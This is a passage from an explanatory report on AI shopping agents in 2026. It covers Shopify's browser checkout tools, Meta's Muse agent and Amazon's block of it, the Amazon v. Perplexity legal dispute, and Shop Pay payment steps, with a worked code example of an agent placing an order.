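The change of page also removed the storefront's tools, and the checkout page had none of its own. An agent that had added the $60 lamp with a single call now had an ordinary form to fill in. It could continue by clicking and typing, if the agent's developer allowed this, or ask the shopper to take over.

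Most of the difficult work remained when the tools stopped, because the total still depended on the delivery details and any discount code. A shopper at her computer could finish the order herself, perhaps quickly if Shop Pay had her details. If she had left the agent working in the background, she would have to come back to fill in the checkout forms, where its help would have been most useful.

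Shopify did not say why it stopped there. nekuda put tools that spend money in a separate category because they need the shopper's explicit confirmation, and WebMCP's support for confirmation was unfinished. An early copy of the draft specification included a function called `requestUserInteraction` that let a tool pause and ask the user something, but under the heading for how the browser should implement it, the editors had written "TODO: fill this out". By October, developers could label a tool as having serious or irreversible effects, to signal that a browser or agent should ask the user first. The label did not specify what a shopper should see before agreeing to pay, so Shopify would have to design that step for its own checkout.

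## September 2026: Amazon blocks Meta's Muse and Shopify makes it a partner

On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent that could shop and pay across the web without checkout tools made for agents. Shopify's checkout page still had no such tools. Within two weeks, Amazon had blocked Muse from its store, and Shopify had announced that Muse would pay with Shop Pay. Amazon was already in court over Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity whose built-in agent shopped on Amazon. An appeals court had ruled against Amazon in August, but the court's reasoning may not protect an agent built like Muse.

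### How Muse shops

Users message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp to tell it what they want done. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can keep working after they close the app, and it checks with them before buying anything. At launch, Meta offered Muse only to adults in the United States, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*.

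Muse uses a browser on a virtual machine, a software-based computer that Meta gives each user in its cloud. When Muse opens a lamp shop's website, the visit therefore comes from Meta's cloud rather than the shopper's phone or laptop.

The virtual machine also stores the passwords for any service the user connects. Meta says Muse can use passwords and payment details without seeing them. A second agent, Sentinel, runs separately on the same machine and checks whatever Muse tries to send to the internet. Sentinel can allow the action, block it or ask the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta planned to add a version later in the year that would encrypt the whole machine with a key only the user holds, so that "not even Meta can access it". This suggests that Meta could access the launch version, although it promised to keep the machine's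 data out of its advertising systems.

Meta's launch post said little about how Muse gets through a checkout. Juozas Kaziukėnas, the analyst who had commented on Shopify's robots.txt notice the year before, inspected Muse's code within hours of the launch. He found three checkout modes, which PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* describes:

| Mode | How Muse checks out | Where it can work |
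|---|---|---|
| Browser | Types card details into the merchant's form | Almost any online store |
| Shopify | Exchanges data with Shopify's systems | Stores on Shopify |
| Stripe Link | Pays with Link, Stripe's wallet | Sites that already use Stripe |

In all three modes, the shopper has to choose "Allow" or "Deny" before Muse goes ahead. She can also turn down all three and finish on the merchant's website. Meta's designers reserved these prompts for actions that are hard to undo, because people who have to approve every step soon start approving everything.

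Muse can use the shopper's saved payment method at businesses that accept Link, which Stripe says number more than a million. At other stores, Link issues a single-use virtual card for the purchase she approved. If she approves $66.32 for the lamp, Muse types that card's number into the shop's form, and the shop never receives her real card number. This limits what a dishonest shop could steal, but the shop still receives a form that a program has filled in.

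That is a problem for merchants trying to keep bots out. Brent Peterson, who writes about shopping by agents, commented under Kaziukėnas' post that an agent typing in card details "looks like the spam bots they have been fighting for years". Kaziukėnas predicted that most website operators would block agents that browse their sites, and thought the lasting solution would be WebMCP or server connections such as UCP.

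### Amazon's block

Amazon blocked Muse less than two weeks after the launch. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported the block just after 11 p.m. Pacific time on 20 September. It was already 21 September in Europe, which probably explains why accounts differ on the date. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon.com from Muse. Meta refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026).

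Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons. It complained that Meta had not told it about the agent, that Muse did not identify itself when it visited, and that it appeared to store customers' Amazon credentials.

Meta's launch post largely confirms the complaint about credentials. Muse's secure storage holds any credentials a person shares, including passwords she types into its browser herself. Meta presented this as a protection, and it does make it harder for a confused or manipulated agent to give a password away. But Amazon is worried about having to trust a machine run by another company with access to a customer's account, which can contain addresses, past orders and saved cards. Meta said at launch that the user decides which services Muse connects to and how much access it gets, but this only establishes the customer's consent, not Amazon's.

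Muse's own faults probably do not fully explain the block, because Amazon had been shutting out other companies' software for some time. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had taken steps against crawlers from Meta, Google and Perplexity, and had then added two more OpenAI crawlers to its robots.txt file, one of which fetches live information when a ChatGPT user asks a question. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that a robots.txt file has no legal force and bots can ignore it. The block on Muse went further by stopping customers from using the agent. Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Adidas has also reportedly banned shopping agents from its site.

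Amazon has not rejected purchases by agents in general. In April it joined the technical council that helps steer UCP, on the same day as Meta. It also has its own agent, which shops on other brands' websites.

### Shopify's partnerships with Muse and Instinct

On 21 September, Shopify announced that Muse users would be able to check out with Shop Pay at all the stores it hosts. Albu (2026), in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*, noted on 22 September that the companies had not disclosed their financial terms or said when all Muse users would have the feature. On 8 September, Meta had described Shop Pay as "coming soon" and Kaziukėnas had found the Shopify mode in Muse's code, so the companies had done at least some of the work before they announced the partnership.

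The Shopify mode probably does not use WebMCP. It works through APIs, and Kaziukėnas judged that it was "most likely" Shop Pay over UCP, which would not require Muse to open the merchant's page. Meta named neither protocol in its launch post, so his reading of the code is the best evidence available. Muse has a browser and could in principle call tools on a page, but a partner with permission to complete orders from a server has little reason to do so, and Shopify recommends the server route.

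A week after the Muse announcement, Shopify formed a similar partnership with another agent, Instinct, on the same day it released its WebMCP checkout tools. The shared date is not evidence that Instinct uses those tools. An agent can call tools on an open page without a partnership, but it needs Shopify's permission to complete an order from a server.

Smaller developers such as CartAI and Gratos had spent the summer asking for that permission. PPC Land reports a similar complaint from Manil Uppal, who works on shopping software for agents. He argued that requiring approval from both Shopify and each merchant in practice limits UCP on Shopify to the largest platforms.

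A company that Shopify has chosen as a partner may get merchants' approval much more easily. Manic (2026), in *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel*, reports that a single default setting shared eligible stores' products with Meta on launch day. Sharing a catalogue is not the same as letting an agent take orders, but merchants who had done nothing could find that their products had been shared with Meta. Shopify's default applied to a very large number of other businesses' stores, whereas Amazon was deciding only for its own.

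### What the courts have decided

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began well before Muse. Amazon had asked Perplexity to stop sending shopping agents to its site, and Perplexity agreed but later resumed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). In November 2025 Amazon sent a formal demand to stop, which Perplexity called "bullying". Amazon then sued in federal court in San Francisco.

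The case, *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, concerns Comet's built-in agent, which the courts call the Assistant. Customers had let the Assistant use their password-protected Amazon accounts to browse and buy. Amazon alleged that the Assistant did so without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms. Amazon sued mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, which forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It also sued under a similar California law.

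The dispute was partly about whether the Assistant needed Amazon's permission as well as its users'. On 9 March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, found that it did and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until a court decides the whole case. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the Assistant lacked Amazon's authorisation whatever its users had allowed, and that Amazon's letters to Perplexity had made this clear.

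That view had a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard a case about a company that used Facebook members' accounts with their consent. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Facebook could still withdraw the company's access, and the company broke the law by continuing after Facebook told it by letter to stop. Until Amazon's case, no court had applied that rule to AI agents.

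Perplexity appealed the next day. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction, which had never taken effect, and returned the case to the trial court. The appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the shopper's computer. When she asks it to find a lamp on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for her computer to carry out on Amazon's site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, as EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon’s Court Order Was Waiting On* explains.

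The judges concluded that the shopper was the one accessing Amazon, using Comet as a tool much like an ordinary browser. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under the CFAA, because its claim required Perplexity itself to have accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation. The claim under California law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, but the court still found that the user was the person "accessing or causing the access".

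The judges kept the decision narrow. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes their statement that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They considered only the Assistant's dealings with Amazon.com and did not decide whether Amazon might have other claims against Perplexity. They also assessed Amazon's chances of winning rather than deciding the case. On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, according to FindLaw.

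Muse's browser, unlike Comet's, runs in the developer's cloud, so a machine that Meta operates contacts Amazon directly. This point decided the appeal, so the August ruling does not settle whether Meta or the shopper is accessing the site. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid such direct connections from their own systems.

Meta could argue that the location of the browser should not matter. Someone who reads the news on a rented cloud computer is still the one reading it, and each Muse machine serves a single user and acts on that user's requests. But a court would have to reconcile that argument with *Power Ventures*, in which the users had also consented to the access. Amazon had asked Meta to stay off its site, Meta had refused, and Muse was keeping customers' credentials on Meta's machines. Meta's legal position looks weaker than Perplexity's, although no court has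 ruled on it yet.

Even a clear win for Meta under the CFAA would not force Amazon to give Muse access to its site. The law determines whether an uninvited visitor has broken it, but doesn't require a website to serve every visitor. Nothing in the August ruling stops Amazon from blocking an agent by technical means.

### Whether a retailer should be able to refuse a customer's agent

Retailers have a serious security argument for refusing agents. A retailer has to protect its customers' accounts, which is hard if it can't tell whether a visit comes from a customer, a customer's agent or a thief using a stolen password. An agent that buys the wrong item or overlooks a delivery charge also leaves the retailer with an unhappy customer. SiliconANGLE reports that Amazon similarly argued in the case of Comet that agents would make its service worse for shoppers.

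These concerns justify setting conditions for agents more easily than they justify a complete ban. A retailer could require agents to identify themselves, limit what they may do in an account and ask the customer to confirm each order. Amazon has said that outside agents should operate openly, but an agent that identifies itself to a retailer that blocks agents only becomes easier to block. To give agents a reason to identify themselves, Amazon has to admit some of those that do.

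Amazon also has a reason to refuse outside agents because it sells ads in its search results, and an agent looking for the cheapest suitable lamp has no reason to favor a sponsored one. EMARKETER describes outside agents as a danger to that income. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to stifle competition with its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Perplexity gains from this account of Amazon's motives, but it fits the breadth of Amazon's blocks better than security alone does.

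Besides losing that income, Amazon could become a warehouse that fills orders. If shoppers began every purchase by asking Muse, Meta would decide which stores they hear about. Scot Wingo, whose company helps retailers prepare for AI shopping, told Modern Retail that Amazon wants to be "the front door" and not "the back end of the internet". That is an ordinary commercial aim, and a shop has no general duty to help another company come between it and its customers, but it is a poor reason to treat that company as a hacker.

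Shoppers, however, have an interest in being able to use agents. They are entitled to use their own accounts, and an agent may help them compare prices or, if they have difficulty using a website, shop at all. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which joined the American Civil Liberties Union in a brief opposing Amazon's reading of the law, welcomed the August ruling as a win for users' control. Mozilla backed Perplexity in a separate brief. As a browser maker, it has good reason to worry about a rule that would let a website make a customer's choice of software illegal.

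Amazon's own shopping agent weakens its case further. Retail Media Breakfast Club's *Amazon Wants Your Store Open* argues that Amazon treats a customer's permission as sufficient when its agent shops at another brand's store, but insufficient when an outside agent shops on Amazon. Amazon's agent may need less sensitive access than Comet or Muse, since buying from a public storefront doesn't always require an account. Even so, it is hard to defend accepting a customer's permission only for one's own agent.

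A refusal also does more harm when it comes from a larger retailer. If a small lamp shop blocks Muse, the shopper can send it to another shop. If Amazon blocks it, she may have to give up either her agent or a large part of what she normally buys, and it becomes harder for new agents to compete with Amazon's. So the case for limiting a retailer's right to refuse is strongest for the largest retailers, and it fits better in competition law than in a law against hacking.

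Outside agents are less of a threat to Shopify than to Amazon, because Shopify earns money when its merchants sell, whichever agent brings the shopper. But Shopify is selective too, and it had accepted Meta while developers such as Gratos were still waiting. A small developer's agent could be kept out of Shopify's server programme just as Muse was kept out of Amazon, and its best remaining way to reach a Shopify checkout was through the page in the shopper's browser.

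## 28 September 2026: the three checkout tools, step by step

Since 28 September 2026, agents have been able to use three tools on a Shopify checkout page in the shopper's browser. `get_checkout` reads the purchase, `update_checkout` changes it, and `complete_checkout` places the order. Shopify calls the set Checkout WebMCP.

Shopify's developer *Changelog* (2026) lists the release as "WebMCP support for checkout". Gil Greenberg, a product manager on Shopify's agentic commerce team, argued for it in the press. McSaveney quotes him as saying, "Shopping with an agent shouldn't feel like watching paint dry."

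Shopify said the tools were available to "all eligible Shopify merchants", who did not need to install anything. McSaveney notes that the documentation did not describe how to turn the checkout tools off, although developers of Hydrogen storefronts can disable the storefront tools with one setting.

The tools work through the checkout already open on the page, and an agent can use them to do things the shopper could do there herself. The announcement also said that they "don't expose a new API", meaning a new way for outside software to send requests to a store.

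### What each tool does

The browser tools cover three of the five checkout operations in UCP, leaving out create and cancel. An agent doesn't need to create a checkout, because the shopper's tab already has one open. It can't cancel one, but a shopper who changes her mind can leave the page.

`get_checkout` needs no inputs and returns the items, the totals, the delivery options with their prices, and messages about anything that still blocks the order. Since it reads the checkout in the shopper's own tab, the reply includes whatever she has already filled in. For example, she could type her address herself and then ask the agent which delivery method would arrive by Friday. On the "Thank you" page, the tool returns the receipt.

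An agent will often need to call `get_checkout` more than once. The shopper may change something while the agent is working, or may have to do something the agent can't, such as sign in to Shop Pay. Shopify tells agents to refresh their list of tools and read the checkout again after any step the shopper has handled.

`update_checkout` changes the shopper's contact details, delivery, discount codes, declared fields and payment. Declared fields hold extra information that a particular order needs and that UCP has no standard field for, such as the customs code for a parcel to South Korea. The checkout describes each declared field, so the agent can tell what to ask the shopper for. If the agent supplied the code while the shopper was filling her cart, and the store accepted it, the code carries over to the checkout. It later appears on the order, where nobody can edit it.

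The tool returns the checkout with everything recalculated, so one reply can show that a new address is valid, that it removed a delivery method and that it raised the tax.

Shopify describes the tool as replacing these details, so sending only some of them could erase the rest. For example, if the checkout has an email address and the agent sends contact details with only a phone number, the email address could disappear. It is safest for the agent to resend everything that should stay.

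`complete_checkout` tries to place the order, and the agent may call it only after the shopper has agreed, as Southern reported in *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (2026). The attempt can fail if, for example, her bank declines the card or another customer has bought the last pair of shoes. The bank may also ask for a 3D Secure check, which she completes on the checkout page while the agent waits.

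All three tools return the same checkout object as Shopify's server tools, so a developer who has built an agent for Checkout MCP can reuse the code that reads it. The storefront tools return a short text summary along with the data, so an agent has to allow for the difference when it moves between the storefront and the checkout.

An agent also has to distinguish a failed call from a successful call that reports a problem. A failed call returns an error object. If the call succeeds but the order still lacks a phone number, it returns an ordinary checkout object with a message about the phone number. Sending the same call again might help after a failure, but it won't supply the missing number.

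### What the design rules out

An agent cannot change the items at checkout. `update_checkout` ignores any new list of items the agent sends. If the checkout contains one pair of shoes and the agent asks for two, the reply will still show one, so the agent needs to check the reply before telling the shopper that it has ordered two.

Shopify does not explain this restriction, but it limits the harm an agent can do by misunderstanding the shopper. She has usually seen her cart before she gets to the checkout, and there the agent can get the delivery or a discount wrong but can't swap the shoes for another pair. The restriction also makes small corrections slower. If she notices that she has chosen the wrong size, someone has to return to the storefront, change the cart and open the checkout again. By late October, agents could use a tool called `navigate_to_storefront` to return to the storefront.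 Once the new checkout is open, the agent should read it from the beginning, because the other size may have a different price or come from a different warehouse.

`update_checkout` also ignores attribution, which is information about which advertisement, website or app led to a sale. Shopify shows developers how to add this information to the link to the merchant's page in its tutorial for the server tools. An agent on the checkout page can't record its part in the sale in the same way. This could matter to a developer who hopes to earn a commission, and to a merchant who wants to know how many orders come from agents.

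The tools don't take a checkout ID either. They act only on the checkout open in that tab. If the shopper has a shoe shop open in one tab and a lamp shop in another, the agent can't send her discount code to the wrong shop by mixing up two IDs, but it still has to call the tool on the right page.

The agent also doesn't send a login token with its calls. Shopify says that the page, the shopper's session and the state of the checkout determine what each tool can do. If the shopper has signed in, the agent works with the details her session makes available, but if she is a guest, it has to get her address from her. Shopify also asks agents to identify themselves through Web Bot Auth, a method for signing an automated visitor's web requests so that a site can tell who runs it. The signature goes with the browser's requests to the site and is not an input to the tool.

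Changes made through the tools go through the checkout's usual validation, so a tool will reject any postcode that the form would reject. Shopify also tells agents not to bypass a tool by operating the page's controls themselves. If `update_checkout` rejects a change, for example, the agent should not try to enter it in the form instead. This is an instruction to developers, and the documentation describes no technical measure that enforces it.

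### A worked purchase

The shop and the shopper in this example are fictional, and the replies leave out most of what a real store would return. The field names follow UCP.

Ana has put an $80 pair of running shoes in her cart. She asks her agent to order them with express delivery, which costs $12, and to use a code that takes 10 percent off the shoes. The discount lowers the price of the shoes to $72. Ana lives in Oregon, which has no sales tax, so the total with delivery should be $84.

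The agent calls `proceed_to_checkout`, and the checkout page opens with her email address, home address and saved Shop Pay card filled in. The calls below leave out the payment details to keep the example short.

The agent's developer has written a small function for calling the tools:

```js
async function call(name, inputs = {}) {
  const tools = await document.modelContext.getTools();
  const tool = tools.find(t =>
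    t.name === name &&
    t.window === window &&
    t.origin === location.origin
  );
  const reply = await document.modelContext.executeTool(
    tool,
    JSON.stringify(inputs)
  );
  return JSON.parse(reply);
}
```

The function fetches the current list of tools and picks the one with the right name. It checks that the tool belongs to the checkout page itself, because a frame on the page could contain a tool with the same name. It then sends the inputs as text, as Chrome 153 requires, and converts the reply into data.

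The agent starts by reading the checkout:

```js
let checkout = await call('get_checkout');
```

The reply includes:

```json
{
  "status": "ready_for_complete",
  "buyer": { "email": "ana@example.com" },
  "line_items": [
    {
      "item": { "title": "Running shoes", "price": 8000 },
      "quantity": 1
    }
  ],
  "fulfillment": {
    "methods": [{
      "id": "shipping",
      "selected_destination_id": "home",
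      "groups": [{
        "id": "parcel_1",
        "selected_option_id": "standard",
        "options": [
          {
            "id": "standard",
            "totals": [{ "type": "total", "amount": 600 }]
          },
          {
            "id": "express",
            "totals": [{ "type": "total", "amount": 1200 }]
          }
        ]
      }]
    }]
  },
  "totals": [
    { "type": "subtotal", "amount": 8000 },
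    { "type": "fulfillment", "amount": 600 },
    { "type": "total", "amount": 8600 }
  ]
}
```

The amounts are in cents, so the total is $86. The status shows that the store could already accept this order, but the order has standard delivery at $6 and no discount, which isn't what Ana asked for. An agent that checked only the status would ask her to approve the wrong purchase.

The agent therefore selects express delivery and adds the code:

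```js
const details = {
  buyer: { email: 'ana@example.com' },
  fulfillment: {
    methods: [{
      id: 'shipping',
      selected_destination_id: 'home',
      groups: [{
        id: 'parcel_1',
        selected_option_id: 'express'
      }]
    }]
  },
  discounts: { codes: ['STEP10'] }
};

checkout = await call('update_checkout', { checkout: details });
```

The shop recalculates the order and finds a problem:

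```json
{
  "status": "incomplete",
  "totals": [
    { "type": "subtotal", "amount": 8000 },
    { "type": "discount", "amount": -800 },
    { "type": "fulfillment", "amount": 1200 },
    { "type": "total", "amount": 8400 }
  ],
  "messages": [{
    "type": "error",
    "code": "missing",
    "path": "$.buyer.phone_number",
    "severity": "recoverable",
    "content": "Express delivery needs a phone number."
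  }]
}
```

The total is now right, but the status is `incomplete` again. This shop's express courier calls customers before it delivers, so the express option requires a phone number. The `path` identifies the missing field, and the problem is `recoverable`, so the agent can fix it. The agent should not make up a number, so it asks Ana for hers.

```js
details.buyer.phone_number = '+15035550142';

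checkout = await call('update_checkout', { checkout: details });
```

This call sends the email address, delivery choice and discount code again along with the phone number, so that the update doesn't remove them. The reply no longer contains a problem:

```json
{
  "status": "ready_for_complete",
  "totals": [
    { "type": "subtotal", "amount": 8000 },
    { "type": "discount", "amount": -800 },
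    { "type": "fulfillment", "amount": 1200 },
    { "type": "total", "amount": 8400 }
  ],
  "messages": []
}
```

The agent should still compare the figures with Ana's request. If her code had expired, the shop might have let her buy the shoes at full price, for a total of $92.

It shows her the order and the $84 total. She agrees, and it makes the last call:

```js
checkout = await call('complete_checkout');
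```

The payment goes through, and the agent gets a receipt:

```json
{
  "status": "completed",
  "order": { "id": "1042" },
  "totals": [
    { "type": "total", "amount": 8400 }
  ]
}
```

Ana could follow all this in her tab, where the total fell from $86 to $84 and then the "Thank you" page appeared.

If the browser leaves the checkout page before the reply arrives, the agent gets `null`, even though the shop may have accepted the order. UCP covers uncertain cases like this for server tools by requiring an idempotency key, but the browser tools have no input for one. The agent should therefore refresh its list of tools and call `get_checkout` before trying to pay again. If the tab has reached the "Thank you" page, `get_checkout` will return Ana's receipt.

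### Checkouts without the tools

Loupia told French readers that they could now entrust an entire purchase from a Shopify store to an agent. This was true of many ordinary orders, but several kinds of checkout had no tools at launch, so "eligible" in Shopify's announcement depends on the checkout as well as the merchant. For example, a shop could have the tools for members of the public but not for its trade customers.

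McSaveney's account from mid-October lists four exclusions:

- **Three-page checkouts**, unless the shopper was using Shop Pay. Shopify later added a tool for moving between the pages.
- **Business-to-business checkouts**, where a company buys from a merchant, perhaps at a negotiated price.
- **Embedded checkouts**, such as those in an AI assistant's window.
- **In-app checkouts**, which a mobile app displays using Shopify's software.

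The last two exclude some developers who had followed Shopify's earlier advice. In its 2025 robots.txt notice, Shopify had directed them to Checkout Kit, where the new tools did not work.

Shopify's documentation from late November also lists some less common exclusions: checkouts that contain another shop's merchandise, draft orders (which a merchant prepares for a customer to pay), changes to existing orders, and requests for an outstanding payment. McSaveney's list does not mention these, but Shopify probably excluded them from the start, since its later releases generally extended the tools.

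According to Shopify's documentation, agent support for WebMCP is limited to Chromium-based browsers. A shopper using Safari could therefore have an ordinary checkout open but no agent that could call the tools.

After the checkout page opens, an agent can refresh its tool list to check for the three checkout tools. On an eligible checkout, these replace the storefront tools, according to Shopify's *WebMCP tools*. If they don't appear, the agent must tell the shopper to finish the purchase on the page.

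The shopper may also have to step in partway through an eligible checkout, because the tools don't cover steps that a merchant's apps add, such as ticking a box to confirm that she has measured her feet. Once she has completed the step, the agent can read the checkout again and continue.

Many browser agents can click and type, so they could try to fill in an excluded checkout without the tools. An agent that follows Shopify's documentation will instead hand over purchases that it might have been able to finish. Shopify's rule seems reasonable for unusual orders, because the missing tools may mean that the checkout involves something they weren't designed to handle. The rule is harder to justify for a simple pair of shoes on a three-page checkout.

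### Browser tools or Checkout MCP

Checkout WebMCP and Checkout MCP produce the same kind of checkout object, but they suit different agents:

| | Checkout MCP | Checkout WebMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent runs | On its developer's server | In the shopper's browser |
| Which checkout it uses | One it has created and refers to by ID | The one open in the tab |
| How it identifies itself | A token or a signed request | Web Bot Auth on the browser's requests |
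| Whether it can change the items | Yes | No |
| Whether it can cancel the checkout | Yes | No |
| What happens when the shopper must act | The agent sends her the `continue_url` | She acts on the page already open |

Shopify recommends Checkout MCP unless the agent is already in the shopper's browser, mainly because an agent on a server controls the checkout session. The agent can keep preparing Ana's order after she closes her laptop, works whether she uses Chrome or Safari, and can add a pair of socks without returning to the storefront.

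Shopify's server also makes some common mistakes easier to recover from. Payments have an idempotency key, and if an agent accidentally converts the same cart into a checkout twice, the second request returns the same unfinished checkout.

An agent that is already on the checkout page would gain much less from switching to the server, and the browser tools are clearly the better choice for it. If it switched, it would have to create a second checkout for shoes that are already in the first one, and Ana would no longer see its changes in her open tab. The second checkout would also lack any details she had entered on the page.

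Shopify's recommendation is less helpful to developers who don't have Shopify's permission to complete orders from a server. The browser tools don't require that permission, so a service such as Gratos could in principle use them to finish a purchase that Shopify would not let it complete from its server. Gratos would first need an agent in the customer's browser, which is a demanding requirement for a gifting website.

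Developers could also combine the two. Shopify offers a toolkit for AI coding assistants with a setting that opens the `continue_url` in the shopper's browser as soon as a purchase needs her. Before 28 September, an agent in that browser would have found a page of forms. Now, if the checkout is eligible, the agent can call `get_checkout` and continue from where the server stopped.

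## How an agent pays with Shop Pay

Ana had already saved her card in Shop Pay, so when her agent bought her running shoes, it only had to specify which saved card to charge and never had the card number. An agent can also complete most of the checkout for a shopper without a Shop Pay account, but the shopper has to choose the payment method.

### How Shop Pay works for a person

The first time a shopper uses Shop Pay, Shopify saves her addresses and payment methods. At the next store that offers it, she enters her email address. If Shopify recognises the email address, it asks her for a one-time password and then shows her saved details. She checks the order and presses "Pay now". Shopify's *Shop Component API* describes these steps for businesses that run their own checkout, and they are much the same in a Shopify store.

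Shop Pay, the wallet shoppers see, is separate from Shopify Payments, the service through which a merchant accepts cards and receives the money. McSaveney notes that the wallet comes bundled with the payment service, so a store that takes cards through another company may not have Shop Pay for an agent to use. Shopify has been loosening this link. In June 2026 it opened the wallet to brands on other platforms, according to The Paypers' *Shopify opens Shop Pay to all brands on any platform*, and it planned to add local and regional payment methods.

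Shopify put its network at more than 250 million shoppers that month, according to Digital Applied (2026). That figure doesn't show how many had used the wallet recently, so sales are a better guide. PYMNTS's *Shopify President* reports from a call with analysts that Shop Pay handled about $29 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2025, 67 percent more than a year earlier. Shopify's total for that quarter was about $92 billion, judging by its growth since, so shoppers used Shop Pay for just under a third of sales by value. Shopify Payments handled 65 percent.

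So a large minority of spending at Shopify stores already went through Shop Pay, the wallet that agents can now use. The $29 billion is what shoppers spent, though Digital Commerce 360 calls it "revenue".

### Paying with a saved card in the browser

Suppose Ana isn't signed in to Shop Pay when she reaches the checkout. Her agent stops and asks her to sign in on the page. After she enters the one-time password, the agent refreshes its list of tools and reads the checkout again. On a three-page checkout, signing in could make the tools appear for the first time.

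An agent that can read Ana's messages might be able to find the password and enter it for her. But then the password would no longer show that Ana was present, and Shopify lists Shop Pay login as a step the shopper takes herself.

Once she has signed in, the agent can see which cards she has saved. The browser and server tools return the same kind of checkout object, so this simplified reply uses the format in Shopify's *Shop Pay payment handler specification*:

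```json
{
  "payment": {
    "instruments": [
      {
        "id": "saved_1",
        "handler_id": "shop_pay",
        "type": "shop_pay",
        "selected": true,
        "display": { "description": "Everyday card •••• 4821" }
      },
      {
        "id": "saved_2",
        "handler_id": "shop_pay",
        "type": "shop_pay",
        "selected": false,
        "display": { "description": "Joint card •••• 0937" }
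      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The checkout has selected her everyday card, but Ana wants to use the joint card. The agent adds her choice to the details it has already collected and sends them all together:

```js
details.payment = {
  instruments: [{
    id: 'saved_2',
    handler_id: 'shop_pay',
    type: 'shop_pay',
    selected: true
  }]
};

checkout = await call('update_checkout', { checkout: details });
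```

The call contains only a reference to the card. Shopify looks up the card, recalculates the checkout and returns it. Changing the card can change the price, so the agent shows Ana the final order and calls `complete_checkout` if she agrees. Shopify then charges the joint card.

The reply can also include the card's brand, its expiry date, the bank that issued it and any nickname Ana has given it. These details help the agent follow an instruction such as "use the joint card". Shopify tells developers not to extract information from the description because its format may change, so the agent should get the nickname from the nickname's own field.

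The agent does not receive the full card number or the security code. In the draft Universal Commerce Protocol, a reference to a saved payment method works only with the business that supplied the reference. Having a reference doesn't guarantee that the card is ready to charge, and the draft warns agents not to assume it is just because the checkout doesn't request card details.

These limits cover only what the tools return, but a browser agent may also take screenshots. If Ana types a new card number into the page, a screenshot sent to a language model could include it. A careful developer would pause screenshots while she enters payment details.

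### Guests and new cards

An agent using the tools cannot enter a new card. If Ana had no Shop Pay account, or wanted to use a card she hadn't saved, she would have to enter or choose the card on the page herself.

The agent can still supply a guest's billing address, the address her bank has on record for the card. This is often the same as the delivery address, but it would be different if Ana sent the shoes to her brother. The agent can fill in both addresses, apply the discount and choose the delivery method, then leave Ana to choose how to pay.

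This is much less work than filling in the whole checkout, but Ana has to be there to do it. If she pays with PayPal, she may also have to go through PayPal's pages, where Shopify's checkout tools aren't available. Guest checkout is therefore better suited to someone who is watching the purchase than to someone who has left the agent working in the background.

Keeping new card numbers out of the tools avoids several problems. For an agent to enter a number, the shopper would first have to give it one, probably in a conversation that passes through a language model and may stay in the developer's records. Companies that handle card numbers have to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security rules. A tool that accepted any number and reported whether the payment worked would also help thieves, who often test stolen card numbers by making small purchases.

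Other ways of paying through agents allow new cards. Meta's Muse can type a single-use card number into an ordinary checkout form. On the server side, the store in Amadon's report advertised a payment handler for cards such as Visa and Mastercard alongside the one for Shop Pay. So Shopify could have designed the browser tools to take card numbers, but chose not to.

The choice also favours Shopify's own wallet. A shopper with a card in Shop Pay can let her agent select it, while one whose cards are in another wallet has to step in. The security reasons justify keeping raw card numbers away from agents, but they don't explain why an agent shouldn't select a card by reference from another company's wallet. Shopify may simply have started with the wallet it controls.

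### When the bank asks for proof

After the agent calls `complete_checkout`, Ana's bank may still ask for a 3D Secure check. European rules require this kind of check for many online payments, so agents will probably need the shopper's help more often in Europe than in the United States.

The agent waits while Ana completes the check in the same tab. It then refreshes its tool list and calls `get_checkout`. If the payment went through, the reply contains her receipt. If it didn't, the agent can tell her what went wrong and offer another saved card.

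The agent should read the checkout before it tries to pay again, as it should after any unclear result. The Universal Commerce Protocol has a stricter version of this rule for servers. Once the merchant's system has accepted an order and started processing it, the agent may not change the checkout or try to complete it again. The agent can keep requesting the current state until the checkout expires, but it should wait between requests.

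When the agent runs on a server, the shopper may not have the merchant's page open for the bank's check, so Shopify returns the checkout with the status `complete_in_progress` and a web address for the check. The agent's app opens that address for her and then reads the checkout again. If the app doesn't support this step, the merchant's system sends the purchase back for the shopper to finish. These extra steps aren't needed in a browser, where the bank's request appears on a page she already has open.

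### Payment tokens and the server-side Shop Pay handler

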